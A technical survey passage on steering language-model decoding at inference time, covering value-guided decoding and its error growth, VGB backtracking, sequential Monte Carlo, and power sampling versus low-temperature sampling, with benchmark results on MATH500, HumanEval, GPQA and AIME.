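Rohatgi and colleagues construct two examples in which the errors are bounded but systematic. In the first, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if the text contains no *c* and 0 otherwise. The correct distribution is uniform over strings of *a* and *b*. The scorer gives exact values except for prefixes ending in *a*, which it overestimates by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, so the decoder writes *a* with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half.

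With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each letter is an a with probability 52.4 percent instead of the correct 50 percent. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length, while its random variation grows only with the square root of the length. The total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to restore the correct distribution, is about 13 percent for 50 letters, 41 percent for 500 and 91 percent for 5,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 500 letters, it is about 4 percent. Every response still gets the full reward, so a test that reported only average reward would not detect the error.

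In the second example, the errors do reduce the reward. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and $\eta$ is one divided by the length. The exact rule writes 1 about 73 percent of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter, so each token affects the score one step late. All candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and the decoder samples from the base model, with an average reward of 0.5. This happens even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the correct value. A scorer might behave this way if a mistake becomes easy to recognize only after the next few words.

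### Noise, unfamiliar prefixes and selection

The first source of error is noise in the training data. With right-or-wrong rewards and $\eta = 0.1$, $W$ is nearly proportional to the chance of success, so the relative error in estimating that chance is what matters for decoding. Estimating it to within 1 percent of its value (one standard error) takes about 23,000 rollouts if the base model succeeds 30 percent of the time from a prefix, and almost a million if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. A network needs fewer rollouts per prefix because it also learns from similar prefixes, but low chances of success are still the hardest to estimate.

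A second source of error is that steering changes which prefixes appear. In the two-branch tree with equally likely branches, the base model reaches the ending worth 1 in 2.5 percent of its responses, while the exact rule at $\eta = 0.1$ reaches it in 99.7 percent. A scorer trained on the base model's text therefore has very few examples of the text the steered decoder usually produces, and it can be badly wrong on that text even if its average training error is small. Q♯ reduces this mismatch by using the steered decoder to write the openings of its training examples.

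The third source is selection, which favors overrated candidates. Suppose the candidates' true values have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scorer adds independent errors with standard deviation $s$. If both follow normal distributions, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that consists of error is, on average,

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

Half of the lead is error when the errors are as large as the real differences, and 99 percent is error when they are ten times as large, which is plausible for candidates that differ by one token. Choosing among more candidates increases the real gain and the overestimate in the same proportion, but if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the extra candidates mostly increase the overestimate. Sampling with the exponential rule still favors overrated tokens, and with many candidates the sampled token's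 score is too high by $s^2/\eta$ on average.

Taking the highest score can fail even when every score is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for beam search with base-policy values. In a version of their example, each response is a string of 20 binary digits. A response that begins with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A response that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1/512 after an initial 1 and 1/1,024 after an initial 0, so a beam of up to 512 prefixes drops every prefix that begins with 0 and ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling responses in proportion to base-model probability times reward gives an average reward of about 0.33. Beam search can do better in other cases, and it would succeed here with best-case values. But it fails on a similar example with exact soft values, because those values are calculated as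 if the decoder will sample its later tokens.

### What two guarantees cover

Transfer Q\* and Q♯ both come with theorems that limit how far they can fall short, but the theorems concern different kinds of shortfall.

Theorem 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues compares Transfer Q\* with $\rho^*$, the policy that earns the highest expected reward when there is no penalty. For a model tuned on the target reward with penalty strength $\eta_{\text{tune}}$, the loss in expected reward is at most

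$$\eta_{\text{tune}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \eta\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ adds up the decoder's divergence from the tuned model over the tokens of the response. The first term limits how much the tuned model itself can lose. It maximizes reward minus the penalty, so it cannot trail $\rho^*$ in reward by more than the penalty $\rho^*$ would pay. The second term is the minimum that steering gains back, since the decoder departs from the tuned model only when the expected gain covers the penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest tuning $\eta$ to minimize $\eta h(x)$, but the bound subtracts this term, so it is tightest where the term is largest.

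The proof assumes that tuning solved the penalized problem exactly and that the decoder knows the average reward of the tuned model's completions. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sampling error, even though their algorithm estimates each average from a single rollout. The theorem covers only direct transfer. It bounds the loss from using the tuned model's values in place of the best possible ones, but doesn't show how estimation errors accumulate.

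The bound can be very loose. If one response earns the highest reward and the base model writes it with probability $p$, the first term is $\eta_{\text{tune}}\log(1/p)$. For 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each, $\log(1/p)$ is 69, so at $\eta_{\text{tune}} = 0.1$ this term allows a loss of 6.9, even if rewards run only from 0 to 1. The theorem also limits the divergence from the base model to $(1/\eta_{\text{tune}} + T/\eta)$ times the maximum reward. With the tested $\eta = 1$ and 2,048-token limit, that is more than 2,000 times the maximum reward.

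Theorem 4.4 of Zhou and colleagues accounts for estimation error. It bounds how far Q♯ falls short of the exact rule in expected reward minus the KL penalty, summed over $K$ rounds of training. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$, or almost as fast as $1/K$ if the base model's completions of each prefix earn nearly equal rewards.

Zhou and colleagues call the result a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, though it is often described as a regret bound. In the version they analyze, every training response contains one random token, and the bound excludes the reward lost to it. A regret bound would require replacing that random choice with an algorithm that explores more carefully.

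Besides deterministic transitions, the theorem assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the true distribution of rewards. It also assumes that the training procedure's predictions, over all the rounds, are nearly as good as the true distribution's. Training a large network by gradient descent does not guarantee such predictions.

The bound also grows with the vocabulary size and with a factor that can reach $e^{1/\eta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 50,000 tokens and $\eta = 0.1$, the product of these two factors can reach 1.1 billion. Even if all the other factors were one, guaranteeing an average shortfall below 1 would take over a billion rounds. The experiments used two rounds, though each collected far more data than a round in the theorem. For answers scored only as right or wrong, Zhou and colleagues give a simpler bound that replaces the exponential with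 $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance of success after a token. Taken literally, this bound is infinite whenever the base model can finish with a wrong answer, because $p$ is zero after the last token of that answer.

### Copying partial texts that deserve more weight

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for inconsistent scores while the text is still growing. It keeps a population of partial texts and repeats three steps:

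1. Extend each text by one token, drawn with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $\hat W$.
2. Weight each text by the normalizing constant from that draw, divided by the text's score before the draw.
3. Draw a new population in proportion to the weights, so that texts with high weights get copied and texts with low weights tend to disappear.

At the last token, the decoder uses the true reward instead of the estimate. If the scores are consistent, the weights are all equal and step 3 has no systematic effect.

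In the two-branch tree, 62 percent of the texts go left under base-policy values at $\eta = 0.1$. At the second choice, each text on the left gets a weight of 1 and each text on the right gets a weight of about 670, because base-policy guidance makes the right-hand texts too unlikely by that factor relative to the left-hand ones. The texts on the right make up 38 percent of the population but hold 99.75 percent of the weight, so the next draw restores the correct balance. The correction fails only if no text has gone right, which happens less than 1 percent of the time with ten texts.

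In longer responses, the method can drop a good opening because the scorer rates it too low early on, and later steps can't bring it back. Repeated copying can also leave every text in the population with the same opening. A larger population reduces both problems, and the samples approach the correct distribution as it grows, but each additional text adds computation.

Zhao and colleagues call the scores that look ahead "twist functions" and the method twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The ideal twist is $W$. Their training method, contrastive twist learning, raises the scores of prefixes typical of the correct distribution and lowers those of prefixes that the current twists make too common. The twists are therefore trained partly on text the decoder would write, which reduces the mismatch caused by steering.

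Zhao and colleagues also provide a way to measure accumulated error. Comparing a decoder's distribution with the correct one requires the constant $Z(x)$. Sequential Monte Carlo can't compute it exactly but gives a lower bound on its logarithm, and Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound that requires one exact sample from the correct distribution. With both bounds, they can estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions in each direction. One divergence is large when the decoder often writes responses it should rarely write, and the other is large when it rarely writes responses it should write often. Average reward can hide both faults, as in the example with a's and b's.

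Zhao and colleagues report that twisted sequential Monte Carlo improved controlled generation. Power-SMC adapts the approach to the power distribution, which is proportional to the base model's whole-sequence probability raised to a power above 1.

### Deleting tokens and trying again

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which keeps a single text but lets the decoder delete its last token. The possible prefixes form a tree, and the decoder takes a random walk on it. From the prefix $y_{\le t}$, it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

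$$\text{add token } z:\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\hat W(x,y_{\le t},z) \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last token}:\ \hat W(x,y_{\le t})$$

The decoder weights each token it could add as ordinary guided decoding does. In the version used for analysis, it also stays where it is half the time, so that the walk converges to a stationary distribution.

If the scorer overrates a prefix, the prefixes one token longer have lower scores than its score implied, and the decoder is more likely to delete a token. If the scorer overrates the current prefix by a factor of three but scores the longer ones accurately, the decoder deletes a token 75 percent of the time. In the example with delayed scores, the scores don't distinguish a good next token from a bad one until one step later. The decoder deletes a 0 about 65 percent of the time and a 1 about 41 percent of the time.

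Errors in the middle of the tree do not affect the walk's long-run distribution over finished responses. Let the connection between a prefix and its one-token extension $y_{\le t}$ have weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\hat W(x,y_{\le t})$. Multiplying the weights of the moves at any prefix by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of that prefix gives these connection weights. The walk therefore crosses each connection equally often in both directions, and in the long run it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished response has only one connection. If the decoder uses the response's true reward, that connection has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\eta)$, which is the correct probability up to a constant.

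Intermediate errors still affect how long the walk takes. Theorem 4.1 assumes exact final rewards and estimates within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ at every prefix. Under these assumptions, the walk takes about $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and if it ends at a finished response, that response is a nearly exact sample. The walk may have to run about $T$ times to end at one, for a total of roughly $T^3$ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a modification that reduces this total to $T^2$.

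The number of steps grows with the square of the response length $T$ because the decoder backtracks. Even with exact scores, adding and deleting tokens have equal total weight inside the tree, so the text grows and shrinks at random, and a random walk needs about $T^2$ steps to cover a distance of $T$. A 500-token response therefore takes about 250,000 steps, each requiring scores for the whole vocabulary. Treating the response as ten blocks of 50 tokens would reduce this to about 100 steps, but the decoder would then have to generate candidate blocks.

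One can instead generate complete responses and accept each with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\eta)$, which needs no scorer and is also exact. But if the correct distribution doubles the probability of every token in some 100-token response, this method takes about $10^{30}$ attempts. VGB avoids both this exponential number of attempts and the exponential growth of errors.

Theorem 4.2 gives a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. The final reward can also be an estimate, and the error only has to be small on average over prefixes from the correct distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 500 tokens, at least 90 percent of responses drawn from the correct distribution have a probability at most about 290,000 times too low, compared with a worst-case factor of about $10^{41}$ for ordinary guided decoding with the same $\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore shows that errors need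 not grow exponentially with the number of tokens $T$, but the required number of steps grows as $T^5$, which is impractical at over $10^{13}$ for 500 tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that three weaker assumptions are not enough for any efficient algorithm: a small average relative error on the base model's own text, a small absolute error in $\hat W$, and a small mean squared error in the soft value. This is a problem for existing scorers because low error on the training data usually establishes something closer to one of these three.

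Several papers from 2026 extend VGB. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* treats it as a special case of a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* relates VGB's walk mathematically to a variant of sequential Monte Carlo. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* applies VGB to models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* extends it to continuous outputs and proves a result relating the scorer's average relative error to how fast the walk converges.

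### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on short texts with right-or-wrong rewards. Their implementation stops at the first finished response, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, can bias the result. When they trained a scorer for the task with a, b and c, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than ordinary guided decoding did, and its advantage grew with length.

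A harder test used sequences of 32 brackets that had to close in the right order. The base model, a small transformer trained from scratch, had seen mostly square brackets and often failed to complete sequences that began with only round ones. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions and compared VGB with two methods that choose among candidate blocks. They varied the block length from 1 to 16 and the number of candidates from 2 to 32. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct responses.

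The results were less clear when Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better than ordinary guided decoding, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the test cases and on the share of distinct test cases.

In the last task, which needed no trained scorer, the same Qwen model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method blocks any token that contains the letter but doesn't account for whether a good sentence can still follow. VGB scored the text so far with the same check, multiplied by a fixed factor below one for each token still to be written. That factor doesn't change which next token ordinary guided decoding prefers, but in VGB it sets how often the decoder goes back. Over a wide range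 of factors, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the usual method's, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability. Even this crude score improved the writing when the decoder could undo its choices, though VGB generally needed more computation.

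## Next-token probability as a short-horizon score

A decoder can also score text without a reward model by using the base model's own probability, on the assumption that more probable responses are more often right. Predictive-Decoding scored its rollouts this way by default. The choice of horizon still matters, because favoring probable tokens often produces different text from favoring probable responses.

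### Sharpening tokens or whole responses

Low-temperature sampling raises every next-token probability to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one at each step. This is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\alpha$. The power distribution raises the probability of the whole response to the power $\alpha$ and rescales only once:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

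Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the equivalence of the two a common misconception. Suppose a response begins with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (0.6). A has only one possible continuation, and B has three equally likely ones, so there are four possible responses, one with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.2. The table gives the chance that the response begins with A.

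| Method | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| Power distribution | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |

At $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it favors B. The power distribution gives A the same weight of 0.16 but gives B only $3\times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it favors A. As $\alpha$ grows, low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, while the power distribution concentrates on the most probable response.

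Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that for any $\alpha$ above 1, the two distributions can have almost no overlap, even for two-token responses. Their construction makes B much more probable than A but divides B's probability among a very large number of continuations.

### The missing lookahead factor

To find the power distribution's rule for the next token, add up $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\alpha$ over all responses that begin with a given prefix. The probability of the earlier tokens is the same for every candidate and drops out, which leaves

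$$\pi_\alpha(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(x,y_{\le t}), \qquad \zeta(x,y_{\le t}) = \sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})^\alpha$$

Here $y_{>t}$ is the tokens after position $t$. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Low-temperature sampling uses the first factor but leaves out $\zeta$, which depends on how the text can continue. In the example, $\zeta$ is 1 after A and $3\times(1/3)^\alpha$ after B, which equals $1/3$ at $\alpha = 2$ and $1/27$ at $\alpha = 4$.

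One power of the probability can serve as the weight in an average over the base model's completions:

$$\zeta(x,y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})^{\alpha-1}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

This is an exponentiated soft value. Take the reward $r(x,y) = (\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and set $\eta = 1$. The KL-penalized solution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\alpha$, the power distribution, and the soft value of a prefix is

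$$V_1(x,y_{\le t}) = (\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x) + \log\zeta(x,y_{\le t})$$

A sequence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the first term is the prefix's reward so far. The second term, $\log\zeta$, is the soft value of the reward still to come. Low-temperature sampling ignores the second term. Like ARGS, it chooses each token using a score of the text so far, although its score is exact.

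Multiplying the low-temperature probabilities along a response shows the effect of the omission. The result is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\prod_t S_t}, \qquad S_t = \sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})^\alpha$$

The sum $S_t$ is 1 where the base model puts all its probability on one next token, and it shrinks as the probability spreads across more tokens. Dividing by $S_t$ therefore favors responses that pass through positions where the probability is spread out. At $\alpha = 2$, $S_t$ is $1/3$ after B, so low-temperature sampling makes the responses that begin with B three times too likely relative to the one that begins with A.

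### Rewriting the text so far

Computing $\zeta$ exactly would require every possible completion. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, the samples follow the target distribution. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, and replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

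$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)^\alpha\; q(y\mid y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\alpha\; q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. It does this ten times before adding the next block.

Because the rewriting also uses a temperature of $1/\alpha$, most of this ratio cancels, leaving the product of $S_t$ over the rewritten positions in the new version divided by the same product for the old one. The sampler therefore favors the version that passes through more certain positions. In the example at $\alpha = 2$, it always accepts a switch from B to A but accepts the reverse only a third of the time, which raises the share of A from 31 to 57 percent.

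The table shows the accuracy that Karan and Du reported in October 2025 with $\alpha = 4$. They compared their sampler with models trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on problems from MATH.

| Test and model | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
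| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

The gains they emphasize, 25.2 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.9 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, are relative to sampling at temperature 1. Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 and 37.2 of those points. Only the remaining 5.8 and 14.7 can be due to sharpening whole responses instead of tokens. The comparison with GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini is also weak, because GRPO training lowered the model's HumanEval score.

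Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. Given many attempts at each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling found at least one correct answer to about as many problems as the base model did, while the GRPO model did so for fewer.

At the average response length of 679 tokens, the sampler generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. This multiple grows in proportion to response length because later rewrites can start anywhere in a longer text. The sampler also has to finish each rewrite before starting the next.

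### Estimating the factor from rollouts

Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ directly. For each of 8 candidates, the base model generates 8 rollouts, and the decoder averages the rollouts' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. It multiplies this average by the candidate's probability raised to $\alpha$, then samples a candidate in proportion to the result. Each average is correct in expectation, but dividing by the total over candidates introduces a bias. A jackknife correction, which recomputes the result with one rollout left out at a time, makes this bias shrink as the inverse square of the number of rollouts. To save time, the decoder works in blocks and cuts the rollouts short, so its estimate leaves out the part of $\zeta$ that depends on later text.

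Their toy example, a model asked for 2 + 2, shows how much the factor can help. The model starts with a plan 40 percent of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.95. Otherwise it guesses and is right with probability 0.55, so its overall accuracy is 71 percent. At $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling guesses 84 percent of the time and reaches only 74 percent accuracy. The power distribution reaches 86 percent because the planned correct answer is the most probable complete response.

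With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 70.8 percent on MATH500 and 75.6 percent on HumanEval, against 70.6 and 62.2 percent for Karan and Du's sampler. Ji and colleagues also report that it was up to about ten times faster. However, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's own implementation took nearly twice as long as the other power samplers they tested. With 8 candidate blocks of 192 tokens and 8 rollouts of the same length for each, the base model generates 72 tokens for every one the decoder keeps. The running time depends heavily on how well the hardware runs the rollouts in parallel.

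Eight rollouts are also very few for this average. At $\alpha = 4$, a rollout whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's counts about 3.3 million times as much. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the most probable rollout and behaves more like a best-case value than a soft value.

### Correcting with weights

In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use sequential Monte Carlo instead of rollouts. They sample 64 partial texts at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ and multiply each text's weight by $S_t$ at every token. They prove that, among methods that choose the next token from the prefix alone, only sampling at this temperature makes the new weight independent of the token drawn. Every 64 tokens, the decoder copies some texts and drops others if a few hold most of the weight.

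The weights reflect uncertainty at tokens already generated, so they correct a choice only after it is made. In the example, all texts have equal weight after the first token. With $\alpha = 2$, texts that began with B lose two thirds of their weight at the second token, which restores the correct 57 percent for A. In a long response, the correction can come too late, so Azizi and colleagues raise $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens.

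Power-SMC scored 71.5 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. It took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Karan and Du's sampler took 28.3 times as long. Power-SMC was the most accurate method that needs no training in 13 of 16 combinations of four models and four tests. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 72.6 percent when the decoder did not copy or discard texts along the way and only chose among them at the end. Without the gradual rise in $\alpha$, accuracy fell to 74.0 percent.

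### Rewriting at decision points

In May 2026, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu changed only where Karan and Du's sampler starts rewriting. A proof may depend on an early choice between induction and contradiction, followed by hundreds of tokens that carry it out. A random starting point usually falls among those later tokens, so the sampler keeps revising details of one approach. Their version favors positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just risen. It picks a position with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise, and adjusts the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the same.

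GPT-5.6 Sol judged the points where rewrites began on MATH500, without knowing which method had produced each cut. It labeled 19.6 percent of the new starting points as real decisions, compared with 5.6 percent of random ones.

They also prove that, in an idealized tree of responses, the number of rewrites their sampler needs grows with the number of decisions. With random starting points, it can grow with the number of tokens. But the proof assumes that all complete responses have nearly equal probability under the power distribution, and therefore under the base model. The theorem thus describes how fast the sampler moves between approaches in a setting where sharpening changes little and a single ordinary sample would already be close to the target.

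The experiments are more informative, partly because they average eight runs on most tests and so can also be used to check the earlier claims. The table gives each sampler's gain over low temperature in percentage points. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH500, random | MATH500, entropy | GPQA, random | GPQA, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 9.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
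| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.8 | 10.7 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2.3 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |

Karan and Du's sampler, with its random starting points, kept a moderate advantage on mathematics but had almost none on science questions. This replication did not reproduce the 7.1-point gain on GPQA that Karan and Du had reported with Phi-3.5-mini. Starting at rises in entropy helped a great deal with the two Qwen2.5 models but little with the others. On MATH500, its lead over random starting points was statistically significant for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Qwen3-8B-Base.

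### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these methods do not come close to the power distribution at practical budgets. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 texts at $\alpha = 4$, the effective number of texts fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 texts descended from only 6 distinct prefixes. The log-probabilities of the final texts also barely changed as $\alpha$ rose from 1.5 to 4, whereas samples from the true power distribution should become steadily more probable.

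They make a similar case against Karan and Du's sampler, which they say accepts almost any rewrite with a higher probability, regardless of how likely the sampler was to propose it. Their reasoning works for rewrites drawn at temperature 1, where the acceptance ratio reduces to the ratio of the two texts' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. But Karan and Du used low-temperature rewrites, for which the proposal probabilities cancel most of the difference between the two texts and so can't be ignored. The sampler may still converge slowly because, as Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu argue, it rarely revisits early decisions.

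If the samplers miss their target, something else must explain the gains. Talwar and colleagues tried a simpler method that generates 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most probable and copies them to get back to 16. They also tried ordinary best-of-N, choosing the finished response with the highest total or average per-token log-probability. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

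| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned toward the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

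The method with resampling came within a point of Power-SMC on all three models, well within the margin of error for 500 problems. On the base model, the better version of ordinary best-of-N recovered only 4.1 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu likewise found that ordinary best-of-N usually scored lower than their sampler, even when best-of-N could generate at least as many tokens. It scored lower in all six comparisons with candidates drawn at temperature 1, and in five of six with low-temperature candidates. They did not test the version with resampling, so the two sets of results are compatible.

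Looking ahead can therefore help even if the decoder never reaches the power distribution. Best-of-N with resampling is a beam search over blocks that bases each choice on up to 64 tokens, while low-temperature sampling considers one at a time. The benefit again depended on the task, and on GPQA this method scored 1.7 to 2.9 points below low-temperature sampling on all three models.

Talwar and colleagues also tested the power distribution itself by fine-tuning each model toward it. They used the reward $(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a KL penalty, an objective that the power distribution maximizes at $\eta = 1$. Training started from low-temperature sampling, so it only had to add the effect of $\zeta$. Fine-tuning gave the best results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0 percent on GPQA against 35.1 percent for low-temperature sampling. On Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC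 on MATH500. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the responses became so short that the researchers reported no score.

### Does the most probable response deserve to win?

The collapse into short answers comes from the target distribution itself. Each uncertain token lowers the probability of the response, so stopping early avoids further reductions. Suppose a base model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise writes a full answer that includes 20 choices between two equally likely words. Each of the million or so full answers then has a probability of about one in a million. At $\alpha = 4$, the power distribution favors the empty answer by more than a million to one, while low-temperature sampling would give it about once in a trillion attempts. Adding the correct lookahead factor to low-temperature sampling would therefore make it return an empty answer almost every time.

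Talwar and colleagues suggest that the approximate samplers avoid the problem because they don't converge. In Karan and Du's tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses averaged 679 tokens under power sampling and 600 from the base model, which fits this explanation.

Sequence probability also counts each wording of an answer separately. If the three continuations of B all stated the same answer in different words, the base model would give that answer 60 percent of the time, but the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$ would give it only 16 percent. A majority vote avoids this penalty by counting together all responses that reach the same answer. In tests by Ji and colleagues on MATH500, a vote over 16 responses scored higher than their power sampler with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (78.9 against 75.8 percent) but lower with Qwen2.5-7B (67.0 against 70.8 percent).

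A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer. In the toy example about 2 + 2, suppose guessing leads to the wrong answer 90 percent of the time instead of 45. The wrong guess is then the most probable complete response. The base model is right 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$ and 17 percent for low-temperature sampling. Looking ahead helps find more probable sequences here, but the answers are more accurate without any sharpening.

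Experiments show signs of the same problem. In token-matched tests by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 77.6 percent of MATH500 problems with a single low-temperature response. Accuracy fell to 74.4 percent when they sampled several such responses and chose the one with the highest average log-probability. Ji and colleagues found that $\alpha = 8$ did worse than $\alpha = 4$ or 5 with their sampler.

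Harder problems test the assumption more strictly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with 30 problems a year across two exams. The table shows accuracy from one run of greedy decoding and at least eight runs of each sampling method.

| Model and year | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
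|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

Power sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one of the four cases, and in that case it only matched greedy decoding. On MATH500, the same sampler gained 2.35 to 3.50 points over sampling at temperature 0.6. With so few AIME problems, small differences mean little. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu had more encouraging results on the 2026 exam, where their sampler scored 1.5 to 6.7 points above low temperature across five models. They tested two of those gains, and neither was statistically significant.

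On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. These increases suggest that power sampling did worse because it favored repetitive text. Once a text starts to loop, the base model gives each next token a probability near 1, so continuing the loop barely lowers the text's probability. A sampler that prefers high-probability continuations will tend to stay in the loop.

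Zhang and colleagues then compared the base model's preferences with those of a model trained to answer correctly. They let Qwen3-4B-Base sample as usual, but wherever its most probable token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's token. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 18.44 percent, close to the trained model's 19.32. Part of the gain came from the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", which by itself raised accuracy to 13.23 percent. When the decoder used the same opening but then inserted the base model's most probable token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.74 percent. The base model's next-token probabilities therefore often favored the wrong token at the few positions that accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.
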